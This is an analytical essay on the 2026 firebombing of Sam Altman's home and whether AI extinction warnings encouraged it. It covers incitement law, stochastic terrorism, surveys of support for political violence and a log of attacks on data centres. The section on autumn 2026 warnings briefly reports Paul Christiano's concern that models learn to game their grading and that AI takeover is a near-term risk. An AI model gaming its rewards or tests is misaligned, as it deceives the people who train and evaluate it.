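Krishnan's accusation revived an argument about Yudkowsky's TIME article of March 2023. In the article, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems, with limits on computing power that would also apply to governments and armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that they should fear a breach of the halt more than a shooting conflict between nations.

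Critics shortened this almost at once. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt gave the line about an airstrike as if it were the article's title and summarised the proposal as "data centers should be bombed". Yudkowsky says that he never called for bombing data centres and that people who put those words in quotation marks are lying. The summary is fair about the act, since an airstrike is a kind of bombing. But it leaves out that governments would carry out the strike, after making an agreement and giving a warning, so a reader could think he wanted volunteers to do it.

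Yudkowsky's own record is not quite as clean as his essay suggests. He also dismissed as fabricated a quote in which he supposedly proposed "nuking datacenters". The exact phrase wasn't his, but critics had some basis for mentioning nuclear weapons. One reader produced an earlier spoken remark in which he had imagined a treaty between the United States and China that involved the use of nuclear weapons. A reply quoted Yudkowsky's apology for the remark, in which he said he had been speaking off the cuff and did not endorse it as policy.

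The larger dispute is whether someone who wants governments to use force can consistently condemn a firebombing. Yudkowsky answers that lawful force is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a few authorities whose rules people can learn, and anyone who follows those rules is safe. Under his proposed law, Altman would have to stop trying to build superintelligence but would have nothing else to fear. People can't protect themselves from a firebomber in the same way, because they can't know what he forbids or when he will be satisfied.

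Most people accept this distinction. They pay taxes that the state would collect by force if it had to, but they would call it robbery if a neighbour took their money that way. Supporting a war also doesn't commit anyone to firebombing the homes of enemy officials.

The distinction is harder to apply to a country that never signed the treaty. When the article came out, critics objected that attacking such a country would not be treaty enforcement in the usual sense. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The council could approve an airstrike if its permanent members supported the ban, but a strike without approval would probably be illegal. Yudkowsky can still say that the strike would be predictable and avoidable, since the country would have been warned. That makes it different from terrorism but does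 not necessarily make it lawful.

A few readers rejected his distinction for the opposite reason. One asked what people should do if the law refuses to act. Another cited Parliament's war against Charles I, in which the rebels claimed to defend rules that the king was breaking, and argued that nobody should expect or even hope that sane people will never act against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. This is close to the reasoning the accusers fear, and it appeared under an essay written to refute it. Those who replied said that such revolts succeed mainly through civil war, and rarely in countries with elections and working police. In April 2026, people who wanted to stop AI could still vote, protest and sue.

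### Who shares the blame

Even if warnings about extinction make violence more likely, it doesn't follow that the people who give them are to blame. Wright held that people aren't morally responsible when others react to their words by doing things they never supported or meant to encourage, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten democracy. But he thought it fair to ask whether certain kinds of speech make violence more likely, so that careful people can change how they say things.

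On that basis, Krishnan's word "incite" is too strong. Yudkowsky and PauseAI had opposed violence for years. A more modest criticism would be that they knew their message could reach unstable people and did too little about it. PauseAI's warning to the suspect in December and Stop AI's answer on its forum are evidence against this, but Mowshowitz accepted a version of it. He wrote that campaigners who hear violent people repeat their words should take "a hard look" at their messaging, although he didn't think this proved they had caused anything.

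Yudkowsky accepted less, though he agreed that leaders should ask their followers to behave. He even agreed that society has reason to penalise a movement that seems to benefit from violence, since its leaders might otherwise send out assassins and then disown them. But he argued that no movement can prevent every attack, given how common mental illness is, and that the public can't let one "madman" decide what it may discuss. This is a persuasive defence of the right to speak, but it leaves open Mowshowitz's narrower question of which words to choose.

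Wright also pointed to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had given $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many proposed AI rules and had backed a ten-year ban on state regulation. Wright saw no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as a bigger cause of the attack than the impression that people like Brockman were keeping such arguments out of politics. The suspect did complain in January that nobody had voted for the risk. But by his own account, his fear began with videos by Yudkowsky and others, and he still had some hope for regulation. The evidence about the suspect therefore suggests that the arguments mattered more than Wright allowed.

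Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, also warned against treating all critics of AI alike, telling Goldman that groups asking for regulation or a pause are clearly different from those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment and, at the margins, violence, as it did with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century.

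### The companies' own warnings

Several writers replied to Lehane and Krishnan that the industry itself had frightened people. Gizmodo argued that AI executives "were the doomers" when it suited them, and that their warnings were partly a sales tactic. It recalled that Altman had described the bad outcome of AI as "lights-out for all of us". Platformer quoted Musk, who said in 2014 that developers were "summoning the demon", and Amodei, who wrote in a January 2026 essay that "Humanity needs to wake up."

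Weiss-Blatt had made much the same complaint years earlier. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she named Altman "Exhibit A" of what she called AI panic marketing. Her remarks to Goldman after the attack were only about campaigners.

Some evidence suggests that an executive's words reached the suspect. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) reports that the suspect's document cites Amodei's prediction that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The complaint doesn't quote these passages, so RealClearMarkets may have seen a fuller text or confused the document with the suspect's essays. But in January the suspect had compared AI to a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing, which suggests that he knew the figure. Amodei gave the estimate at an Axios event in September 2025, and it covers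 bad outcomes in general, not only extinction.

If the report is right, anyone who blames Yudkowsky for telling people about the danger would also have to blame Amodei, and Altman too, since he signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The accusers could answer that the executives give lower odds and say they are working to make AI safe. But a warning from someone building the technology may be more alarming than one from a critic, because the builder has reasons to play the danger down. Such a warning also supports the campaigners' case. None of this excuses reckless language by executives or campaigners.

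Predictions about jobs are probably less relevant to this attack, because the suspect feared extinction more than economic disruption. Angelo listed several, including Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. The economy showed little sign of this at the time. In a study of 6,000 executives published that February, the vast majority said AI had had little effect on their operations, and American employers added 178,000 jobs in March. Lehane complained that extreme predictions kept failing to come true, although many of them were about later years. Fear of unemployment may help explain why strangers applauded the firebombing.

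By July, calls for calmer language extended to the industry. Abrams (2026) opened *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* with the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which technology leaders talk about humanity's last mistake and about children who may not live to reach high school. Abrams's proposal is more even-handed than Krishnan's, but if the people quoted believe what they said, calmer language would give the public a less accurate idea of what they think.

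### The warnings of autumn 2026

The argument changed in September, when more warnings began to come from inside the companies. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. News of his resignation spread so widely that Fortune compared it with earlier warnings by insiders, including Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic in February saying that "the world is in peril." Sharma's warning got about a million views in two days.

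In the debate that followed, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, gave a lecture in Toronto in November, and Forbes Australia quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A takeover would not necessarily mean extinction, but three years is very little time to pass laws or negotiate a treaty.

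OpenAI's public position had also moved. In April, Lehane had stressed that extreme predictions weren't coming true. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI had reached "a new chapter" in its capabilities, and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. He can consistently want such rules and still dislike apocalyptic talk, but he was now treating the danger as serious enough to require a law.

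The new warnings made it harder to describe fear of extinction as something activists had stirred up from outside. They could also make violence more tempting to a person who already thinks force is justified, because a closer danger looks more like grounds for self-defence. But such a person also had less reason to believe that peaceful methods were hopeless, since Altman had backed a slowdown and his company was asking for rules. Nothing suggests that the firebombing led to these changes, and the published explanations are about what AI could now do.

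Coxon's resignation is also a hard case for anyone who thinks people should stop talking about extinction because it might provoke an attack. By that standard, an employee who believed his company's product could kill everyone would have to keep quiet in case a stranger reacted violently. It is unclear whether Krishnan or the others who blamed campaigners in April would apply that standard to Coxon.

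## What would show that words caused the attack

Speech can be illegal incitement, it can help cause an attack, and it can make the speaker morally responsible for the harm. None of these implies the others. A man who urges an angry mob to burn down a house may be guilty of incitement even if everyone goes home without doing it. A reporter who accurately describes a company's misconduct may help cause an attack on its director without breaking any law or doing anything wrong. People who blamed campaigners for the firebombing, and people who defended them, often argued about all three questions at once.

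### The law of incitement

The main American case on incitement is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which set the test that still defines it and requires "imminent lawless action". Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a crowd of hooded figures at an Ohio rally that they might have to take revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, but the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction.

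Imminence is often the hardest part to prove. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the court protected an anti-war demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because at worst he was urging people to break the law at some indefinite time.

The victim of an attack can also sue a speaker for damages, and the same test applies. In 1966, black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants to demand equal treatment. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *When Are Threats Protected Speech?* reports that Charles Evers, a leader of the civil rights organisation NAACP, warned that if anyone went into the "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants sued over their losses, and Mississippi's courts held Evers, the NAACP and many others liable.

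The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). Evers had spoken emotionally, no violence had followed the speech, and the court left open whether he could have been liable if it had. It also held that the NAACP couldn't be liable without a finding that it had authorised or approved unlawful conduct. By that standard, PauseAI would not be liable for an attack merely because the attacker had posted on its server.

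A book arguing that AI will kill everyone and that governments must stop it is not incitement, even if a reader attacks somebody the next day, because it doesn't urge anyone to commit a crime. A book that did recommend violence would probably still be protected, because it wouldn't be urging imminent violence. But publishers can be liable if they knowingly help someone commit a crime. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co* (2009) cites *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a case about a manual for contract killers, in which an appeals court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect such help, however remote the crime.

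A post calling a named executive a murderer is also protected from a charge of incitement, since it accuses him without telling anyone to do anything. He could sue for defamation if readers would think it meant he had actually killed someone, but in an argument about AI most would read it as an opinion about the risks he was taking. Protection would be less certain if the post included his address and a picture in the style of a "wanted" poster. In 2002 a federal appeals court narrowly upheld a verdict against anti-abortion activists over posters of that kind and a website that crossed out the names of murdered doctors. The court treated these as threats, a separate category of unprotected speech.

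A call to attack a named person tonight comes closest to meeting the *Brandenburg* test because it urges an imminent crime. The test also requires that the call be likely to produce the crime, which depends on the audience. A speaker addressing an armed crowd outside the person's house would almost certainly meet the test, while someone posting to a dozen uninterested followers might not. In the second case, a California prosecutor might prefer to charge the speaker with soliciting murder, which is a crime even if nobody acts.

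The document that police say they took from the suspect is closer to incitement than any other speech reported in this case, because it allegedly includes a call for others to kill. But none of the published passages calls for an attack at a particular time. No published statement by PauseAI or Yudkowsky comes close to meeting the legal standard for incitement.

### Stochastic terrorism

The *Brandenburg* test limits what speech the government can punish, but lawful speech can still contribute to an attack. After the firebombing, some people accused journalists and campaigners of "stochastic terrorism", a charge based on this idea. "Stochastic" means random, but with probabilities that could in principle be estimated.

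*Stochastic terrorism* (Angove, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the risk analyst Gordon Woo and its present meaning to an anonymous 2011 blog post. The blogger defined it as using mass communication to stir up attacks that are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable", which makes the speaker the terrorist.

One of the blogger's examples was Byron Williams, who was on his way to kill people at the Tides Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union in 2010 when police in California stopped him after a shootout. The television host Glenn Beck had verbally attacked Tides 29 times in the previous 18 months, and Williams named Beck as a main source of his beliefs about the two organisations. This is fairly good evidence that Beck influenced him, because few other people were talking about Tides and the choice of target is hard to explain without Beck. Altman is much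 more famous and has many kinds of critics, so targeting him doesn't point to the influence of any one of them.

The usual objection, which Tenobrus made, is that the charge can be made to fit any attack afterwards. After a gunman killed six people and wounded the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Arizona in January 2011, many commentators blamed Sarah Palin, whose political committee had published a map with crosshairs over Giffords's district. No evidence emerged that the map had influenced the gunman, who was seriously mentally ill. PolitiFact reported that in April 2026 the broadcaster Ben Ferguson made the same kind of charge against the Democratic Party, saying that words "light the fuse".

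People also tend to blame their opponents. In a survey taken the week after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, 81% of Democrats blamed Republicans for hostile political speech and 86% of Republicans blamed Democrats, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025).

The objection is right about how people usually use the term, but the idea itself can be tested. If attacks are statistically predictable, someone should be able to name the speech and the likely targets in advance, then check whether attacks become more common as more people hear that speech. Nobody is known to have made such a forecast about warnings of extinction from AI.

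### From hearing a message to accepting violence

For a warning about AI to cause an attack, a listener would normally have to believe it, conclude that violence is justified, and then act. Researchers have better evidence about beliefs and attitudes than about acts.

There is some evidence that people believe such warnings when they hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

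Soares helped write both the book and the study, and people who attend such an event are probably more open to the argument than most. The survey covered risk and priorities, not violence, so it supports only the claim that a talk can make newcomers more worried.

The best-known experiments on language and support for violence are three that the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran before the 2010 midterm elections. Participants read campaign advertisements with or without mild violent metaphors, such as "fight" instead of "work" and "battle" instead of "race", and also answered questions about their own aggression and about violence against political leaders (Wadley, 2011, *Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes*).

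| Participants | Design | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 412 adults across the US | read advertisements for two unnamed candidates | violent wording increased support for violence among aggressive people, and young adults were more susceptible than older ones |
| 512 adults across the US | read one advertisement | a large increase among aggressive young adults, no significant effect on anyone else |
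| 384 college students | read an advertisement attributed to a Democrat or a Republican | an increase among aggressive students, whichever party it came from |

Kalmoe assigned the wording at random, so it is reasonable to think the words caused the difference. The results are less secure because the effect did not appear in the sample as a whole, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will often find an effect in one of them by chance. But a similar pattern appeared in all three studies. In a later study, Kalmoe (2017) found that aggressive metaphors made strong partisans with aggressive personalities more likely to take part in politics but discouraged those low in aggression. An average over everyone can therefore hide opposite reactions.

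These experiments measured attitudes soon after people read a short text, and didn't test whether anyone became more likely to commit violence. The advertisements also didn't target anyone or warn that people were about to die. The experiments are a reason for campaigners to avoid talking about a "war" on AI companies, but they are only weak evidence about the effects of a calm argument that AI is dangerous.

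### How many people support violence

A warning might be more dangerous if many listeners already accepted violence, but researchers disagree about how many do. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, argued that earlier surveys, which put support between 8% and 40%, had greatly exaggerated it. One common question asked how much violence was justified and counted four of its five answers as support, so a person who answered at random would look like a supporter 80% of the time. In one of their studies, 31% of people couldn't identify the state in a story they had just read. If all those people answered at random and nobody supported violence, the survey would still report about 25% support.

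Westwood and his co-authors ran four experiments with 4,904 people that described specific crimes and offered clearer answer choices. Their median estimate of support for political violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier work. Even with generous assumptions about inattentive respondents, support was at most 6.86%.

Kalmoe and Mason, in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, replied that their book had already shown how much wording matters, with support for violence ranging from 1% to 80% depending on the question, and the 80% being for the American Revolution. They also objected that the state where a story takes place is a trivial detail, which aggressive people may be more likely to miss while sincerely supporting violence. The appendix to the Westwood paper had mislabelled some of the states.

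That is a fair criticism of the attention check, but the arithmetic about random answers still holds. Ohio State University's *Do Americans really support political violence?* reports later evidence supporting Westwood. An AI system interviewed people about their answers, and most of those who had said yes to violence had misunderstood the question.

More recent surveys also suggest that attitudes are fairly stable. The UC Davis Health announcement *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that support for political violence and willingness to take part in it changed little among more than 8,000 adults between mid-2024 and mid-2025, despite a bitter election, though slightly more people thought violence was justified in at least some circumstances. Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation*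 (2025) reports that Westwood's lab found support for murdering political opponents was about 3% in the weeks before Kirk's death and 1% afterwards.

These surveys are about party politics, but they suggest that a year of angry speech doesn't greatly change what most people think of violence. They can't rule out an effect on a few people. Even 1% of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, while Westwood and his co-authors cited 48 incidents of political violence in all of 2019. Almost everyone who tells a pollster that they support violence never commits any, so the important question is how the few who do differ from the rest.

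### Lone attackers and mental illness

Mental illness is one possible difference. *A False Dichotomy?* (2014), by Emily Corner and Paul Gill, compared 119 lone terrorists with a matched sample of terrorists who belonged to groups. About 32% of the lone terrorists and 3% of the group members had a mental illness, so illness was roughly nine or ten times as common among the lone terrorists. The odds of mental illness were 13.49 times higher for them. In a later article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Gill and Corner overstated the difference by describing this odds ratio as "13.5 times more likely".

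The same article reported that 52% of lone attackers with single-issue causes, such as animal rights or opposition to abortion, had a diagnosed disorder, compared with 25% of those inspired by al-Qaeda. Opposition to AI would presumably count as a single-issue cause, though the study was finished long before any attacks motivated by opposition to AI.

Terrorists as a whole don't seem to be unusually likely to have a mental disorder. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) combined research on 73 samples containing 13,648 people. In the studies that reported diagnoses, 17.4% had had a mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with an estimated 29% of the general population. The paper suggests that lone attackers might be an exception. It also rates every study as having a high risk of bias, partly because many researchers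 had to rely on news and court reports. Reporters may miss an illness or take a neighbour's remark as proof of one.

Illness doesn't rule out an influence from words, and Corner and Gill's title calls the choice between the two false. They found that ill lone attackers were at least as likely as others to stockpile weapons, train and choose their targets carefully, and more likely to seek justification for what they planned. If the suspect sought justification, he may have been looking for arguments to support a decision he had already made.

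### One attacker among millions

If ten million people hear that AI may kill everyone, and within a year one of them attacks an AI executive, having heard the message is almost useless as a warning sign. Police who investigated every listener would find 9,999,999 harmless people and one attacker. Hearing the message also can't be enough to make a person attack. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) similarly observed that many residents spoke out against an Indianapolis data centre, but only one person turned to violence.

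The message may still have had an effect. Whether it did depends on how many attacks the same ten million people would have carried out if they had never heard it, and nobody can observe that. The table gives four possibilities, all of which would produce an average of one attack.

| Effect of the message on the risk | Attacks expected without it | Attacks expected with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times higher | 0.1 | 1 |
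| Twice as high | 0.5 | 1 |
| No effect | 1 | 1 |
| Half as high, perhaps because it leads people into peaceful protest | 2 | 1 |

We can't determine from a single attack which row is right. We can't even estimate the average well, because a count of one is statistically compatible with anything from about 0.03 to 5.6 expected attacks. If the true rate doubled from one attack a year to two, researchers would need more than 20 years of records on each side of the change to have a good chance of detecting it.

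Comparing how often people who heard the message and people who didn't attack AI executives would also be misleading. Someone who has never heard that AI is dangerous has little reason to attack an AI executive, so the message would seem to add to violence even if it only changed the target of a man who was already going to attack someone. That change would still be bad for Altman, but to find out whether the message added to the total violence, researchers would have to count attacks on everybody.

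Evidence about the individual is more promising. The suspect traced his fear of AI to videos he had watched, so words almost certainly shaped what he feared and probably whom he targeted. No published evidence shows that any speech turned this fear into a plan to kill. Dated searches, messages or drafts from February to April could provide such evidence if they showed that he came across an argument for killing and changed his plans soon afterwards. If he was already planning to kill when he found the argument, it would look more like an excuse than a cause.

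The same test should apply to other possible influences. He had talked about Luigi Mangione and had noticed that people excused the killing Mangione is accused of, so public approval of an earlier attack may have mattered more than any warning about AI. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) blamed the industry's habit of describing AI as inevitable and disruptive, which can make people desperate. This explanation is plausible and close to Platformer's argument about votes and laws, but it has the same weakness as blaming campaigners, because millions of people have heard that message too.

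### True warnings, exaggeration and dehumanising language

Wright's distinction between causing violence and being to blame for it is easiest to accept when the warning is true. A doctor who reports that a factory is poisoning a town might expect someone to threaten the factory's owner. Most people would still want her to publish, because the town needs to know and any violence would be someone else's choice.

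Angove similarly argued that only false or misleading demonisation should count as stochastic terrorism. One of his examples was Floyd Corkins, who tried to commit a mass killing at the Family Research Council in 2012 after the Southern Poverty Law Center listed it as an anti-gay group. Angove thought that if the listing was accurate, it would be absurd to call its publishers terrorists, because then nobody could safely describe a hateful group as hateful.

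A test of truth is hard to apply to AI because nobody yet knows whether the warnings of extinction are true. It is also easy to use selectively, because each side in a dispute tends to believe its own warnings. A fairer test would be whether speakers believe what they say, have reasons for it and are open about how sure they are. A scientist who thinks the risk is 10% and says so meets that test. So does a writer who is almost certain and sets out the argument, even if the argument later proves wrong.

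Reckless exaggeration fails that test. For example, an activist might know that an executive had estimated the chance of a bad outcome, but report that he had admitted planning to kill everyone. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed that anyone making an accusation that could plausibly lead to violence has a special duty to check the facts first. This is a good rule, and it also applies to people who accuse campaigners of inciting terrorism.

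Dehumanising language is harder to defend than most exaggeration. Angove pointed out that it is always false, because people are not animals or viruses, and he regarded it as central to stochastic terrorism. But it may not be the most dangerous language when an attacker has a moral motive. In experiments published in 2017, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found that dehumanising victims made people more willing to harm them for gain, but not more willing to harm them as a moral punishment. Punishing somebody normally requires thinking of him as a person who could have behaved better. The letter's call for Altman to redeem himself implies that its writer saw him this way. If this is right, exaggerating an executive's guilt could be riskier than comparing him to vermin.

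Truth isn't always a sufficient defence, either. People objected to printing Altman's address even though it was accurate. In one of the studies Good Authority described, researchers asked people to name the politician doing the most harm to the country. Nearly 20% thought it acceptable to share that politician's location online, far more than supported physical violence.

Responsibility also depends on what speakers know about their audience. An author with millions of readers can't tell which of them is unstable, but a moderator or friend who answers somebody asking about violence knows much more, and so has a stronger duty to discourage him or get help.

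### What speakers can do

Some precautions take almost no effort. Speakers can leave out addresses and violent metaphors, say how uncertain they are, and tell frightened people about something lawful they can do. Executives can stop telling the public that nobody will be able to influence how AI develops. Abrams, who wanted AI leaders to be open about the risks, quoted Amodei's call for a "sober, fact-based" discussion.

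Speakers can also avoid exaggerating how many people support violence. In October 2020, 96% of Democrats and 97% of Republicans rejected physical attacks on their opponents over a supposedly stolen election, but each side thought about half of the other would support such attacks, according to More in Common's *Attitudes towards political violence in the United States*. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found that correcting such beliefs reduced people's own support for violence. Similar corrections might work in the AI debate, where each side sees the other's worst posts. A critic who treats one attacker as typical of everyone who fears AI could make the problem slightly worse.

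Another option is to talk less about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Campaigners who want a larger movement may therefore have a practical reason to change the subject, but those who think extinction is the main danger would have to play down their main reason for concern. Changing the subject might not reduce violence either, because the study tested which messages could mobilise the public, not which ones might appeal to a rare attacker.

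## Other threats and attacks connected with AI

The firebombing of Altman's home was one of a series of attacks and threats over AI. Few of the others concerned human extinction. Many were about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models. Companies were building these across Europe and North America in 2025 and 2026, often near people who didn't want them.

### Incidents from November 2025 to September 2026

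The table leaves out the events of 10 and 12 April. The last column rates the evidence that each incident happened and that AI was the reason for it.

| Date | Target and act | Stated or apparent motive | Outcome | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's San Francisco offices: feared attack | probably extinction | lockdown, no attack | good for the alarm, weak for any plan |
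| November 2025 | data centre building site in Meudon, France: arson | surveillance and weapons | an anarchist cell claimed it | good |
| December 2025 | family of an Indiana councillor: hoax emergency call | unknown | no arrest reported | her account |
| January 2026 | power cables in Berlin: sabotage | fossil fuels and AI's use of power | 45,000 homes lost electricity | good |
| January or February | people involved in a data centre in Troy, Illinois: threats to shoot them | local data centre | one arrest | fairly good |
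| March | people involved in a Californian project: alleged calls to kill them | local data centre | the company sued activists | one side's claim |
| 3 April | unspecified terrorist acts, allegedly planned in Rome | hostility to modern technology | one arrest | an allegation, with a weak link to AI |
| 6 April | Indianapolis councillor's home: 13 shots | local data centre | no suspect named that month | strong for the act, fairly strong for the motive |
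| 7 April | research site in Pisa and power facilities near Bourges: fire attacks | technology's role in war | anarchist cells claimed both | good for the acts, weak link to AI |
| By May | officials in Saline Township, Michigan: death threats | local data centre | the treasurer resigned | her account |
| June | event at the White House: alleged plot to kill | several, including data centres | five arrests | charges not yet tested |
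| July | Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands: balloons of chemicals | corporate power and electricity use | no injuries reported | good |
| September | two AI organisations in Montreal: broken windows and graffiti | data centres, otherwise unclear | police questioned and released a woman | strong for the damage |

Stop AI itself raised the first of these alarms, after it expelled its co-founder Sam Kirchner and he disappeared. Members feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the police and the company, which locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack came, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. The public evidence is mostly about what his former colleagues feared, and it doesn't establish that he intended to hurt anyone.

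The shooting in Indianapolis was probably the most dangerous of the incidents in the table. Ron Gibson, a city-county council member who had just voted for a data centre in his district, woke on 6 April to find 13 bullet holes and a note under his doormat that read "No Data Centers", according to Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* Some shots had landed near where he had played with his child a few hours earlier. The note makes the motive fairly clear, unless somebody other than the shooter left it. A week later, police had help from the FBI but had shared no details of a suspect or motive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It is unconfirmed whether they have since arrested anyone.

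The evidence for the other local American cases is weaker. Heatmap dates the arrest in Troy to February and describes threats against a developer's employees. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (2026) dates it to January and describes threats against city officials or contractors. Both almost certainly describe the same man. The Indiana councillor said that while she was at a meeting about a data centre, somebody "swatted" her family by making a hoax call that sent armed police to them. The timing suggests a connection, but the caller could have had another reason. The developer that filed the Californian lawsuit has an interest in making its opponents look dangerous.

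The case of Saline Township shows how loosely people can use the word "threat". Its treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in May over death threats connected with a data centre project for OpenAI and Oracle. The one example in the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026) is a wish that board members would die of Lyme disease, which is cruel but isn't a threat to kill them, though she may well have received worse. The board had originally voted against rezoning farmland for the project, but its members still faced anger about it.

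The alleged plot at the White House was the most ambitious. The Miami Herald reported that authorities accuse a group of planning to fly explosive drones over a mixed martial arts event on 14 June and shoot people as they fled. The mother of a 19-year-old suspect had called police four days earlier. She said he had joined an online group that complained about government corruption, the Jeffrey Epstein files and data centres using up local water. Prosecutors also cited American support for Israel as a grievance. Calling this an anti-AI plot would be misleading, because there were so many grievances and the target was unrelated to AI.

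The European sabotage belongs to an older anarchist tradition. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) attributes at least 13 attacks since 2011 to the Vulkangruppe, the German network that claimed the Berlin blackout. One of them stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days in 2024. The network cited AI's electricity use in January, but it was attacking power lines and railways long before ChatGPT, so AI may only have given it a new reason to continue. The man arrested in Rome was allegedly inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people in the United States between 1978 and 1996.

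In Montreal, a group of about ten people broke windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute, and at an AI company's building nearby. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) linked the attack to anxiety about an AI doomsday, but the only slogan in the article is "burn the data centers". Mila would also be an odd target for someone who feared extinction, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about it.

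Attacks on robots are harder to classify. People have occasionally sabotaged driverless taxis since they first appeared in San Francisco, where activists put traffic cones on their bonnets to make them stop. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) treats most of this as symbolic. People also damage delivery robots for personal, practical or political reasons. Someone who disables a robotaxi might object to AI, surveillance or cars in general, or might be bored. Without a stated motive, there is little reason to count these acts with the other attacks.

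### Extinction, data centres and jobs

Fear of extinction is the apparent motive in only two cases, the firebombing and the feared attack by Kirchner. These were also the only two to involve OpenAI's buildings or chief executive. Nearly all the other American incidents were about a particular data centre. In France, Germany and the Netherlands, the people responsible objected to what companies or governments were doing with technology, or to how much power it used. Even if Krishnan were right about Moreno-Gama, the influence of the campaigners he blamed in April could therefore explain only a small part of the violence.

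None of the incidents is clearly connected with job losses, although many people worry about losing work to AI. One reason may be that dismissed workers often can't tell whether AI was responsible, let alone whose AI, whereas data centres have known locations and named officials vote on them. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, made a similar point in *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. According to The Soufan Center, he used the term "accountability gap" to describe how AI spreads decisions so widely that no particular person seems responsible for the harmful one. People may then turn their anger on whoever they can identify.

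### Was it a wave?

Journalists described an escalation within days of the firebombing. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote of "an escalating pattern of violence" and gave two other examples. One was the shooting in Indianapolis. The other, which involved no violence, was an election near St Louis in which voters removed councillors who had approved a data centre. The Daily Wire wrote that the gunfire of 12 April, if connected with Altman, would be the third violent episode tied to OpenAI in two weeks. The total is three only if the attack on the house and the threat at the headquarters are counted separately, or if Indianapolis is included, which had no known connection with OpenAI.

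A stricter count is much lower. Five physical attacks in the table, in Meudon, Berlin, Indianapolis, the Netherlands and Montreal, certainly happened and showed some sign of an AI-related motive. The firebombing of Altman's home brings the total to six in eleven months, with two before April, two in April and two afterwards. Only the two in April targeted a person's home. Six attacks are too few to establish a trend, but these figures don't show a steady increase.

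The total also depends heavily on which incidents are included. The Washington Examiner's *They're firebombing CEOs and shooting at local officials* grouped the Altman case with attacks on automatic licence-plate cameras as "techno-terrorism". It cited a Guardian investigation that found at least 33 attacks on cameras in 23 American states. Adding these would raise the count from six to nearly 40, and most of the incidents would then be about police surveillance.

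Nobody seems to have counted AI-related attacks by the same criteria over several years. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton catalogued at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centres in the year to April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That count covers officials, not companies, and includes conduct well short of an attack. Mauro Lubrano pointed out in *A Silent Escalation* that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists and that existing databases often misclassify them, with some listing Kaczynski as an environmentalist.

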